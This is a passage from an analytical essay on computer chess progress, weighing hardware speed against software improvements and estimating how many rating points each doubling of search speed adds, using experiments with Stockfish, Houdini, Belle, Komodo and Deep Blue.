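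Hippke's percentages depend on the size of the whole gap. The gap was 379 points on the CCRL list, where each version plays many different programs. It was 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where new versions play old ones, because matches between closely related programs exaggerate differences in strength. Dividing the 189 points from computing power by these totals gives 50% and 30%, so Hippke credits computing power with 30 to 50% of the progress and software with the rest.

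That calculation probably understates software's contribution. Both totals compare the two versions on equal hardware, so software accounts for all 379 or 631 points. The 189 points from faster computers are an additional gain over the same eight years.

| Source of the total | Software gap | Hardware's share, dividing 189 by the gap | Hardware's share, adding 189 to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL list | 379 | 50% | 33% |
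| Stockfish team's tests | 631 | 30% | 23% |

A gap of 379 points fits the rest of the experiment better than one of 631. The first three doublings of speed closed 189 points, or 63 per doubling, and the older version caught up after five. The last two doublings must therefore have closed 95 points each if the gap was 379, which is a little high, or 221 each if it was 631, which is hard to believe. Measuring both gains in doublings avoids the rating scale. Better software was worth five doublings and faster hardware three, so hardware's share was three-eighths, or 38%.

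By either method, software improved Stockfish more than hardware did between 2013 and 2021. But Hippke played only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less, in matches of roughly 100 games, which leave an error of about 50 points either way. Stockfish was also a very successful project, and both versions were already far stronger than any human, so the result gives little direct evidence about the years in which programs rose from club player to champion.

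### Stockfish on a computer from 1994

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), an earlier experiment by the same author, comes closer to the human range. It examines how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. A hardware overhang exists when existing computers could support much stronger play than the available programs achieve.

Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that scores positions with rules written by people rather than a neural network. It played 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs, which tied the results to known ratings. He then used published benchmarks to match each search speed to a processor and a year. Its rating fell to 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. The 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor introduced in 1994, ran 70 million. On these figures, a desktop computer could have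 matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did it with 480 special chips.

At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the programs of each period was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It shrank on the even slower 386 machines of the 1980s, Hippke thinks because no program can do much when it searches so few positions, however good its methods. He allows for an error of up to two years in the dates and at most 50% in the computing power, but neither would close a gap this large.

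Memory is a more serious concern. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte, which he admits was almost unheard of on a 486. Programs use this memory mainly to store positions they have already examined, to avoid examining them again. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project's wiki, suggests that the advantage is modest. In its tests of Stockfish 15.1, cutting this store from 64 megabytes to one lowered the program's rating by 48 points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to one lowered it by 95 points in four-minute games. If Stockfish 8 lost 95 points on a 486 with less memory, then at the baseline rate of 34 points a year it would have reached Kasparov's level about three years later, around the time of Deep Blue's victory, but still on a home computer.

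The overhang means that computers could have beaten the champion earlier, but the climb would not have shortened by the same number of years, because a program as good as Stockfish 8 would also have reached club level earlier. If better software had made both dates ten years earlier, the climb would have taken just as long. But the overhang was smaller on slower machines, so the club-level date would have moved less than the champion date, and the climb would have been somewhat shorter.

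Stockfish 8 is also strong partly because its developers used computers that did not exist in 1994. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of neural networks for chess, notes that the Stockfish project runs thousands of processor cores continuously to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Programmers in 1994 could not have found small improvements this way, even if their computers could have run the finished program.

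### Software that fits larger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suspected that software and hardware also overlap in another way. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A programmer with a faster machine can use methods that would have been useless on a slow one, so the resulting gain in strength can't be credited to hardware or software alone.

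The share of progress credited to software can depend on whether the program or the computer is changed first. Suppose an old program is rated 2400 on an old computer and 2800 on a new one, while a new program is rated 2700 on the old computer and 3400 on the new one. The total gain is 1,000 points. Changing the program first credits software with 300 points and hardware with 700. Changing the computer first credits software with 600 and hardware with 400. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because 300 of the points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer.

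Christiano proposed two matches to measure this overlap. The first runs the old program on its original hardware and reduces the new program's computing power until the two play equally well. This would show the absolute improvement in software at the task the old program was designed for. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and increases the old program's computing power until it catches up, which would also include the new program's adaptation to modern hardware. In his illustration, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware's computing power in the first match, a 100-fold reduction, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power in the second. Ordinary measurements of software progress would fall somewhere in between, depending on the hardware used for the test.

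He suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. The old hardware would have to keep its original memory. He also wanted to exclude stored openings, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them had taken more computing than the old program's makers could have afforded. He offered $10,000 for a clean and convincing version of the experiment and at least $1,000 for any plausible one.

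In the discussion below the post, Hippke predicted that software would explain about 70% of the progress over 25 years. He reasoned that Stockfish had gained 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, while a 400-fold increase in computing had added 375 points at 70 per doubling. The arithmetic is wrong, because a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings and would add about 600 points, which lowers software's share to 54%. However, the processors he compared a week later had become only eight times as fast in eight years, which would add 210 points and raise software's share to 77%. So even if people agree on the gain per doubling and the program's progress, their estimate of software's share depends heavily on how fast they think computers improved.

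Hippke's two experiments each resemble one of Christiano's matches, but his experiments use different programs from different years, so subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of adaptation. *Useful data* has a better test, on a smaller scale. The Stockfish project played version 17 against version 14 in games of about ten seconds a side and again at about a minute a side, and gave version 14 increasing amounts of extra time. The games started from openings chosen to give one side an advantage, to reduce draws. The table shows version 17's lead in rating points.

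| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead in ten-second games | Lead in one-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

With equal time, the newer version led by the same number of rating points in both settings. But Stockfish 14, the older version, needed about 6 times as much time to catch up in the short games and, by the project's estimate, 16 times as much in the longer ones. Measured in computing power, software progress was therefore nearly three times as large in the longer games, where the extra time is equivalent to a computer six times as fast. Christiano expected this pattern, but it does not prove that programmers had adapted Stockfish to longer games, because the lead in rating points did not grow. The older version gained less from each doubling of time when it already had more, so it needed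 more doublings to make up the same number of points.

Search methods provide a more direct sign of adaptation. On the same wiki page, the project counts the positions that different versions examine from the start of a game to reach a given depth. At 20 plies, Stockfish 10 examined 4.2 million positions, nearly 7 times as many as the 630,000 that Stockfish 17 examined. The ratio was 21 at 30 plies and about 338 at 49 plies. The effective branching factor over the first 30 plies fell from 1.87 to 1.69, whereas Levy and Newborn had put it at 6 in 1991. A small reduction in this factor saves far more in a deep search than in a shallow one, so it helps people with fast computers most. The savings overstate the improvement in play, because newer versions reach a given depth partly by skipping more moves, and a ply of such a search is worth less than a ply of a full one.

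Neural networks raise the same difficulty. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that most of the recent improvement in Go programs came from hardware that made large networks practical, since the underlying search methods were old. Hippke replied that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large network, gained from extra computing in much the same way as traditional chess programs, though it did somewhat worse on slow machines. In his overhang experiment, likewise, Leela needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3000, while Stockfish 8 needed half that computing power.

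In September 2020, Stockfish adopted a neural network designed to run quickly on ordinary processors. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of draws in human chess, puts the gain of Stockfish 12 over version 11 at roughly 130 points. The network evaluates positions better than the old hand-written rules but needs much more arithmetic, so Stockfish recalculates only the parts that a move has changed. When the project switched off this shortcut in a later version, search speed fell by 46% and the program lost 68 points. The shortcut was therefore worth nearly a doubling of hardware speed. But such a network would have been of little use on a 486, so part of the gain belongs under the third item on Christiano's list.

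### What a year of programming effort buys

If software adds a steady number of points each year, that number can go directly into the formula for the climb. But software progress depends on how much work people do, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured both effects using Stockfish's record from 2013 to 2024.

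They needed one series for progress and one for effort. For effort they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that plays trial games for the project. For progress they had 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating, which they converted into efficiency, meaning how much less computing a newer version needs to play equally well:

increase in efficiency = e^(rating gain / 143)

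Efficiency doubles when the rating rises by 143 × ln 2, or about 99 points. A gain of 198 points means that the new version needs a quarter of the computing. They then fitted a standard model from the economics of research, in which A is efficiency and I is effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. A positive β means that progress gets harder as the program improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any given moment. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows at that percentage times λ/β, a ratio economists call the returns to research effort.

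Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392, which gives returns of 0.825. The standard error is 0.15, so values between about 0.5 and 1.1 are compatible with the data. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of effort (23% a year) gives 2.4, almost three times as much, but this doesn't account for the possibility that progress was still slowing toward its long-run rate. With returns of 0.825 and effort growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only 19% a year.

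The evidence that effort matters at all is moderate. If effort had no effect, a result this strong would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004), and a model that included effort predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better than one that did not. But volunteers may contribute more computers when the project is going well, in which case progress also causes effort. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this and say it might overturn the finding.

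The conversion from rating points to efficiency may matter even more. It uses a constant of 143, or 99 points per doubling of speed, which matches the Stockfish project's finding that a 1% speedup adds 1.43 points in one-minute games. In ten-second games the same speedup adds 2.10 points, so a doubling would add 146. Applied to the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13, the constant implies that the older version needed 82 times as much computing to match the newer one, but Hippke measured a factor of 32. For Stockfish 14 and 17, the conversion gives too low a figure instead. It turns a lead of 164 points in one-minute games into a factor of 3, while the project estimated 16 from games in which the versions had unequal time.

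The conversion probably exaggerates early efficiency gains and misses much of the later ones, because extra speed adds fewer points to the newest versions. This would make progress seem to slow more than it did and make the estimated returns too low. A factor of 6 to 16 between July 2021 and September 2024 corresponds to efficiency growth of at least 75% a year, far above the long-run rate of 19% that the model implies.

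Erdil and colleagues' measure of effort is as informative about the length of the climb as their estimate is. They measure effort by counting tests, which are themselves computation. Cheaper computers let the volunteers try more ideas, and the ideas that work improve the program on every machine, including old ones. Hardware therefore contributes to what fixed-hardware comparisons record as software progress, even when the finished program needs no more computing than its predecessor.

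### Progress on fixed hardware in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish has continued to improve without faster computers. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish on one mid-range Intel processor with three different amounts of thinking time.

| Version | Released | 8-second games | 1-minute games | 2.4-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
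| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 |
| 17.1 | March 2025 | 3524 | 3627 | 3646 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

From version 8 to version 18, Stockfish gained 521 points in the fastest games and about 350 in the slower ones. Over nine years, the smaller gain averages 38 points a year, again close to the historical rate for hardware and software together. Progress has slowed since Stockfish adopted a neural network. Between versions 17 and 18, released nearly a year and a half apart, it gained 31 points in the fastest games, 10 in one-minute games and 27 in the longest.

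The project's own figures are higher. It credited version 17.1 with up to 20 points over its predecessor and version 18 with up to 46 points over version 17. Later in 2026, it reported a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. These figures again come from matches between versions of the same program, and "up to" refers to the most favourable result. Most games between programs this strong are draws, which also narrows the rating differences on a list that uses ordinary openings. Against version 17, version 18 won four times as many pairs of games as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

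Much of the recent work uses more computing to train the program before release. Stockfish 18's training method can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and version 19's used hundreds of billions. A new design can still bring a large gain without a bigger network. *Chessformer* reports that Leela gained more than 100 points at each of three time limits when it switched from a network of 195 million adjustable numbers to a newly designed one of 191 million. With the new networks, Leela also beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

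## Whether each doubling of speed adds the same number of points

The baseline assumes that every doubling of speed adds 73 points, from club level to champion level. Self-play tests can check that assumption by matching a program against a copy of itself that has twice the time. Only the time differs, so the score measures the value of the doubling. Nearly all such tests since the 1970s have found that the gain shrinks as the program gets faster. The length of the climb depends on how large the gain is between ratings of 1500 and 2850.

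### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson ran two experiments with Belle in the late 1970s. In the first, a copy that searched P plies played twenty games against a copy that searched P + 1, for every P from 3 to 8. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply copy. Turning the rating formula around converts a score into a rating difference:

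rating difference = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

The four-ply copy's score of 0.80 gives a gap of 400 × log10(4), or about 240 points, and the five-ply copy's score of 0.725 gives about 170. Luck alone could explain the drop. If few games end in draws, a gap of this size estimated from a twenty-game match has a typical error of nearly 100 points.

In Thompson's second, larger experiment, copies that searched to depths of four through nine plies each played twenty games against every other copy, for a total of 300 games. Ratings rose almost linearly with depth until about 2000, then more slowly.

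With a branching factor of 5.5, Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling predicts about 250 points a ply. Belle's results agreed with this between four and six plies, the range in which Newborn had observed existing programs. Copies of Belle that searched deeper gained less than the rule predicted. Thompson didn't test even greater depths, evidently because the games took too long. In 2005 he recalled that the curve was approaching a ceiling, but that Belle had still been on the steep part and nobody could tell where the curve would level off.

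A curve in Newborn's 1997 book on Kasparov and Deep Blue shows playing strength rising almost in a straight line with search depth up to a rating of about 2500, some 500 points above the level where Belle's gains began to shrink.

The shape of the curve also depends on the program. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, compared Hitech with LoTech, a version his team had stripped of most of its chess knowledge. The two gained from extra search at very different rates, and neither followed Belle's curve. So even a precise measurement of Belle would not have shown how many points its rivals gained from each doubling.

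### Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8

Later experimenters could play thousands of games where Thompson had played twenty. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos, a regular on the TalkChess forum, played copies of Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of the early 2010s, against each other. He limited each copy to a fixed number of positions per move instead of a fixed time, so the speed of the computer made no difference. One copy always had twice as many positions as the other. Both limits doubled from match to match, from 4,000 against 2,000 to 16.4 million against 8.2 million. He ran about 40,000 games in total, with 5,000 in each of the six fastest matches, about 2,000 in each of the next three and about 1,000 in each of the last four. The final match alone took three days.

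The first doubling added 303 points. The eleventh, from 2 million positions a move to 4.1 million, added 79, and the thirteenth added 68. Laskos summarised the curve in a rule of thumb, where N is the number of positions per move and ln is the natural logarithm:

gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

The rule gives 313 points for 2,000 positions and 86 for 2 million, both fairly close to his measurements. He warned that it fails below about a thousand positions a move and above about a hundred billion.

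Hippke followed his overhang experiment with a more detailed one, again using Stockfish 8, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The CCRL list rated the engine at 3302 with 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Athlon processor, and he worked out from benchmarks that it examined about 17.5 million positions a move under those conditions. He then played it against a copy of itself that had half the time, and repeated this with ever shorter times, each time subtracting the measured difference from the rating of the faster version. After twelve halvings, the engine examined 4,300 positions a move and had a rating of 1903.

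The table compares the two programs. Stockfish's position counts are about 7% higher than those in the first column. The Houdini ratings are based on an assumed rating of 3200 at 4.1 million positions a move.

| Positions per move | Houdini 3 rating | Gain from next doubling | Stockfish 8 rating | Gain from next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1280 | 303 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 1583 | 280 | 1903 | 335 |
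| 8,000 | 1863 | 237 | 2238 | 201 |
| 16,000 | 2100 | 208 | 2439 | 277 |
| 32,000 | 2308 | 179 | 2716 | 86 |
| 64,000 | 2487 | 156 | 2802 | 175 |
| 128,000 | 2643 | 136 | 2977 | 53 |
| 256,000 | 2779 | 134 | 3030 | 67 |
| 512,000 | 2913 | 115 | 3097 | 108 |
| 1.0 million | 3028 | 93 | 3205 | 35 |
| 2.0 million | 3121 | 79 | 3240 | 28 |
| 4.1 million | 3200 | 78 | 3268 | 20 |
| 8.2 million | 3278 | 68 | 3288 | 14 |
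| 16.4 million | 3346 | – | 3302 | – |

Both curves bend the same way, but Hippke's is much rougher. One doubling adds 53 points, while those on either side of it add 175 and 67. He played only 100 games in the slower matches and 1,000 in the faster half. His smallest gains, between 14 and 35 points, are probably too low. In 3,000 games, a later version, Stockfish 11, gained 49 points when it went from 3.6 million to 6.3 million positions a move, which is less than a doubling. Hippke calculated his ratings downward from 3302, so any gain he underestimated near the top makes all the ratings below it too high.

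### The climb with a modern program

By the ratings in the table, Houdini reaches a club player's 1500 at about 3,300 positions a move and a champion's 2850 at about 370,000. That is a speedup of about 110 times, or 6.8 doublings, which would take about 15 years at the historical doubling time. Historically, computers needed 18.5 doublings to make the same climb, a speedup of about 380,000 times.

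Houdini's place on the rating scale rests on an assumed rating of 3200 when it examines 4.1 million positions a move. Hippke added this figure when he compared Laskos's results with his own, noting that the source did not state a baseline rating and that it was likely close to 3200. But Laskos did give a reference point elsewhere in the same thread. He put Houdini's CCRL rating of 3170 at about 16 doublings above 2,000 positions a move, five doublings beyond the level Hippke rated at 3200. Working back down Laskos's curve from there gives Houdini a rating between 2850 and 2900 at 4.1 million positions. The rating is a range because it is unclear whether the CCRL level is 15 or 16 doublings up.

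| Houdini's rating at 4.1 million positions | Positions per move at 1500 | Positions per move at 2850 | Doublings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3200 (Hippke's assumption) | 3,300 | 370,000 | 6.8 | 110 |
| 2900 (from the CCRL rating) | 6,800 | 2.6 million | 8.6 | 390 |
| 2850 (from the CCRL rating) | 7,700 | 4.1 million | 9.0 | 530 |

The lower ratings are better supported, so nine doublings is a better estimate than 6.8. The estimate rises because lower ratings move the human range to higher speeds, where each doubling adds fewer points. Stockfish 8 gives a smaller figure. It went from 1903 to 2850 in about 4.3 doublings, and if each further halving of speed had lowered its rating by at least 335 points, it would have reached 1500 after at most 1.2 more halvings, for a total of about 5.5 at most.

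All these totals come from adding up the differences between neighbouring copies, and no copy with 2,000 positions a move ever played one with four million. Uri Blass, another forum member, guessed that a match between copies with a fourfold difference in positions would show a smaller gap than two separate doublings added together, which would make the totals too high. Laskos expected the opposite if anything, and argued that small steps are safer because the details of the rating formula hardly matter when two players are close in strength. Neither had tested this. Ratings on lists such as CCRL also come from games between programs, so 2850 there may not mean exactly the same as 2850 among people.

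### Why the historical climb took more doublings

Houdini never changed, yet it needed fewer doublings than the series of programs that kept improving, because it included decades of improvements from the start. The useful comparison is how far ahead of older programs it was at each speed.

The regression line of Thompson and colleagues allows a rough version of that comparison. On that line, a program rated 1500 examined about 10,000 positions in a three-minute move. Houdini was 90 to 440 points stronger when it examined the same number, depending on which starting rating is right. At 4.1 million positions a move, the line is at about 2130, and Houdini was at least 700 points above it. With either starting rating, Houdini's lead grew by about 630 points over 8.7 doublings. Houdini gained about 145 points per doubling over that range, twice the 73 points in the historical record.

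The main reason is probably pruning. Besides the moves that alpha-beta rules out, modern programs skip many that merely look poor, and search others less deeply to check for anything important. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the program discards more than 90% of moves this way, and its effective branching factor falls to about 1.5 in very deep searches. At that factor, a doubling of speed adds 1.7 plies instead of 0.39.

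Each ply of such a search adds less strength, because the program may have discarded the best move. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked how much these methods had changed Thompson's old estimate of 100 points per doubling. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, replied that an extra ply now added about 50 points, often for less than twice the time. Doubling the time typically added 50 to 70 points.

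A tester who posts as fastgm measured both depth and strength by playing Komodo 9.3, a leading program of the 2010s, against itself at nine time limits. The fastest allowed 10 seconds a game plus a tenth of a second a move, and the slowest allowed 256 times as much. Each match had 3,000 games from 1,500 openings, with each side taking both colours, according to fastgm's reply in *Doubling of time control*. Over the eight doublings, the average depth rose from 15.4 plies to 29.9, a gain of 1.8 plies per doubling that hardly varied. The gain in points kept falling, from 144 for the first doubling to 101 for the fourth and 51 for the eighth.

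| Program | Points per ply | Plies per doubling | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, between 1400 and 2000 | 200 | 0.39 | 77 |
| Komodo 9.3, fastest games | 80 | 1.80 | 144 |
| Komodo 9.3, slowest games | 27 | 1.87 | 51 |

The baseline's assumption that exponential growth in speed adds depth in equal steps therefore holds up very well, but its assumption that every ply adds the same number of points does not.

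Better evaluation makes a program stronger without any extra search, so the program reaches ratings of 1500 and 2850 with fewer positions. Since a doubling adds the most points when the search is small, each doubling then adds more points across this human range. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions in a three-minute move, while Houdini reached the same rating with between 370,000 and 4.1 million.

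The figure of seven to nine doublings is therefore an estimate of how long the climb would have taken if programmers in the 1960s had already had the software of 2012. It does not measure how much the programs that actually made the climb gained from faster hardware. Belle and Chess 4.5 are better guides to that, although they cover only the lower and middle part of the range.

### How bent curves can make a straight line

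The historical record can be straight even if every program tested gains less from each successive doubling of speed. Each program appears in the record only once or a few times, on the computers of its own day, and a better program replaces it before its gains shrink much.

Suppose that four successive doublings of speed add 100, 80, 60 and 40 points to an old program rated 2000, and that newer programs appear along the way and add just enough to bring each gain up to 100 points.

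| Doublings since the start | Old program on the newer computer | Points added by newer programs | Best program of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 0 | 2000 |
| 1 | 2100 | 0 | 2100 |
| 2 | 2180 | 20 | 2200 |
| 3 | 2240 | 60 | 2300 |
| 4 | 2280 | 120 | 2400 |

The last column rises by exactly 100 points per doubling, but this combines the effects of faster hardware and better software. Hardware accounts for all 100 points in the first doubling. In the fourth, it adds only 40 points to the old program, and better software supplies the other 60, so the slope overstates the hardware's contribution to that doubling by a factor of 2.5.

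Real software did not have to offset the bend this exactly, because the historical ratings scatter widely enough around the fitted line to hide a moderate curve. Programmers also have reason to tune their programs for the speeds available to them. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test most changes in games of about 30 seconds, where the program examines a few million positions per move, and that nobody optimises it for a few thousand positions per move. If programmers in the 1980s worked similarly, each new program would have performed best at roughly the speeds of its own time.

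On this account, Newborn's curve and Belle's can both be right, because better programs kept appearing during the period Newborn's covers, while Thompson held Belle's program fixed.

### Other opponents

Self-play may also exaggerate the gain. A member of the Computer Chess Club forum calculated in 2003 that the Swedish rating list implied only about 35 points per doubling, compared with the 50 or 80 people usually quoted. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, pointed out that Ernst Heinz, Robert Hyatt and others had already studied whether gains shrink on faster hardware, which could explain part of the difference. He gave the choice of opponents as another reason. In self-play, the deeper copy examines everything the shallower copy does and a little more. Both evaluate positions in the same way, so the deeper copy can win just by finding what the other missed.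 The Swedish testers instead matched programs on fast computers against a range of different programs on slower ones. Extra depth may do less to exploit or counter the weaknesses and strengths of a different program.

Some tests against mixed opponents give figures higher than 35. Gaviota, a program of middling strength, played 2,000 games against ten other programs at each of four time limits, starting from one minute a game plus one second a move. The three doublings added 83, 85 and 77 points, an average of 82. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a forum post, reports that Gaviota gained about 125 points per doubling in self-play once it examined more than 28,000 positions a move. Self-play would explain the gap if it inflates the gain by half, but the testers used different time limits and methods, so the gap may have other causes.

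Nerici guessed that the gain would be even lower against people, because they differ from programs more than programs differ from each other. The limited evidence suggests otherwise. Chess 4.5's results came mainly from games against people, and it still gained more than 60 points per doubling of computer speed. Deep Blue and its predecessors gained 50 to 75 points per doubling against Kasparov, partly because of new software.

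Even after a large correction for self-play, Houdini's climb would take far fewer doublings of speed than the historical one. Suppose self-play doubles every rating difference, so that the true gains are half of what Laskos measured. His slowest copy, which searched 2,000 positions a move, would then already play at about 2050 or better, and the climb would have to start from even smaller searches. If each doubling there gains about half of the 323 points at which his fitted curve begins, the whole range from 1500 to 2850 takes 10 or 11 doublings. That is a speedup of at most about 2,000 times, compared with 380,000 times in the historical record. Inflated self-play figures can account for two or three of the doublings missing from Houdini's climb, and the remaining seven or eight must come mostly from software.

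### The gain for the strongest programs

Programs surpassed the best human players long ago, and doubling their speed now adds fewer points than ever, partly because strong programs draw so many games. The Stockfish project reports that, from a balanced opening, top programs of similar strength now draw almost every game, particularly at longer time limits and on powerful computers. It gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner won nearly ten games for every one it lost, but its score of 58.5% amounts to a lead of only 60 points.

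Laskos's results show the beginning of this pattern. When Houdini played a copy of itself, 16% of games were drawn in his fastest match and 67% in his slowest. At first, the copy that searched more positions won 11 games for each one it lost. That ratio fell to about 4 by the tenth doubling and then stayed there, while the gain kept falling, from 93 points to 68, because more games were drawn.

*Elo gain by core doubling* (fastgm, June 2020) measured the effect of doubling the number of cores, using a processor with 64. Each program played 3,000 games against a copy of itself with half as many cores. Going from one core to two added 91 points for Stockfish 11 and 78 for Komodo 14. Going from 32 to 64 added 47 and 33, and the share of draws rose from 59% to 76% for Stockfish and from 68% to 81% for Komodo. Running two threads on each of the 64 cores added only 14 and 4 more points, but this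 raised the speed by about half and used no new cores.

Doubling the number of cores adds fewer points than doubling the speed of one core, because cores working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. *Useful data* records an older test in which eight cores gave Stockfish 179 points in one-minute games, while eight times as much time on one core gave it 218. The gain from extra time averages 73 points for each of three doublings, the same as the baseline, though the test was at a level of play far above any human's.

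The project repeated the matches that gave Stockfish 14 extra time against Stockfish 17, using balanced openings, and comparing the two sets also shows how much the choice of opening matters. The table converts each drop in Stockfish 17's lead into Stockfish 14's gain per doubling.

| Openings and base time | Gain per doubling, up to 4 times the time | Gain from doubling again |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, 10 seconds | 62 | 59 |
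| Balanced, 10 seconds | 49 | 26 |
| Unbalanced, 1 minute | 38 | 42 |
| Balanced, 1 minute | 26 | 12 |

With balanced openings, the last doubling in the one-minute games added 12 points, and the two versions scored equally in 92% of the pairs of games. With unbalanced openings, the same doubling added 42 points.

To avoid this problem, the project also uses a measure that leaves out the tied pairs. It takes the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, counting a pair double if one program won both games, and multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. The results are not in ordinary rating points, but they can be used to compare one doubling with another. In the balanced one-minute games, each of the first two doublings was worth 52 units and the third 53. By this measure the gain did not shrink over those three doublings, and the fall from 26 rating points to 12 came from the draws.

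Draws do not explain everything. In games of five seconds a side, the project gave each version of Stockfish 20% more time than usual. With unbalanced openings, this added 38 points to version 7 and 41 to version 11, but only 25 to version 15. Since 20% is about a quarter of a doubling, that is roughly 145, 154 and 93 points per doubling. The fall began after version 12 adopted a neural network. A program that judges positions better without search presumably leaves fewer mistakes for search to correct.

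The gains per doubling in today's programs are a poor guide to the climb from club player to champion, and using them in the formula for years would give an estimate that is far too high. At 12 points per doubling, the 1,350-point climb would take 112 doublings, six times as many as it actually took.

Blass (2026) wrote in March in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that a doubling used to add something like 70 points in chess and now adds almost nothing for the top programs. He offered no new measurements, and another member replied that the claim cannot be true at every speed. If doubling the time never helped, halving it repeatedly would never weaken the program. The gain approaches zero only when a program already has enough time to play almost perfectly.

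Decisive results are still common in fast games between opponents of different strength. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports a test in which Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, played 27,000 games against nine strong programs. White won 32% of the games, Black won 6%, and 62% were draws. Stockfish lost about 5%.

Nobody knows how much extra search alone can raise ratings. Laskos extended his Houdini curve to unlimited time and put perfect play at about 4810 on the CCRL scale, some 1,640 points above Houdini's rating there. A forum member who fitted a different curve to the Komodo 9.3 results found that the program would gain less than 100 points beyond its slowest games, however much time it had. In a discussion continued in duncan's *Doubling of time control*, Laskos projected from the Komodo data that doubling would stop helping at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, where the program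 would draw every game against itself. The projections differ by more than a thousand points, although both programs' measured gains fall smoothly over the range tested.

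## How quickly chess computers became faster

The baseline climb takes forty years because it assumes that speed doubles every 2.15 years, the average for all the programs in Thompson and colleagues' record. The fastest chess machines doubled their speed every 1.3 years between 1976 and 1997. The speed of a single modern program, tested on home computers sold between 1989 and 2021, doubled every 2.0 years. At these rates, the baseline's 18.5 doublings would take 24 and 37 years, respectively.

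### The fastest machines

In the 2011 TalkChess forum thread *Nodes per second*, Don asked how fast the leading programs of the past four decades had been. Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, answered from memory, and the table's entries for Chess 4.5 and Cray Blitz come from his answer. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives the same speed for Belle as he does. The other entries come from papers by the builders of Deep Thought and Deep Blue.

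| Year | Machine | Positions per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | 2,600 | Cyber 176 supercomputer |
| 1980 | Belle | 160,000 | Special circuits |
| 1983 | Cray Blitz | 10,000 | Cray supercomputer |
| 1986 | Cray Blitz | 100,000–160,000 | Cray supercomputer |
| 1986 | Hitech | 120,000 | 64 special chips |
| 1987 | ChipTest | 400,000–500,000 | One special chip and its controller |
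| 1988 | Deep Thought | 750,000 | Two chess processors |
| 1991–95 | Deep Thought 2 | 3–5 million | 14 chess processors |
| 1994 | Cray Blitz | 7 million (peak) | Cray supercomputer with 32 processors |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | 480 chess chips |

From Chess 4.5 to Deep Blue, speed rose about 77,000-fold, or 16.2 doublings in 21 years, which is one every 1.3 years. Because the increase was so large, errors in either machine's speed make little difference to the doubling time. Hyatt remembered Deep Blue's average speed as about 100 million positions a second, half the builders' figure, which would make the doubling time 1.4 years. Using the machine's theoretical peak of a billion positions a second would make it 1.1 years.

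The pace was very uneven, though. Speed doubled about six times in the four years between Chess 4.5 and Belle, only about twice in the eight years between Belle and Deep Thought, and then eight times in the nine years between Deep Thought and Deep Blue. A forecaster who extended the first trend in 1980 would have expected Deep Blue's speed in 1987, while one who extended the second in 1988 would have expected it in 2017.

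Both bursts came from machines designed only for chess. Without those machines, the record runs from the Cyber 176 in 1976 to the 32-processor Cray in 1994, and the doubling time is 1.6 years.

### What the special chips did

An ordinary processor works through a chess position one instruction at a time. It looks up a piece, lists the squares that piece can reach, checks what stands on them, and goes on to the next piece. A special circuit can do many of these steps at once. Belle had one circuit for generating moves and another for evaluating positions. *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988) names speed as the advantage of this hardware.

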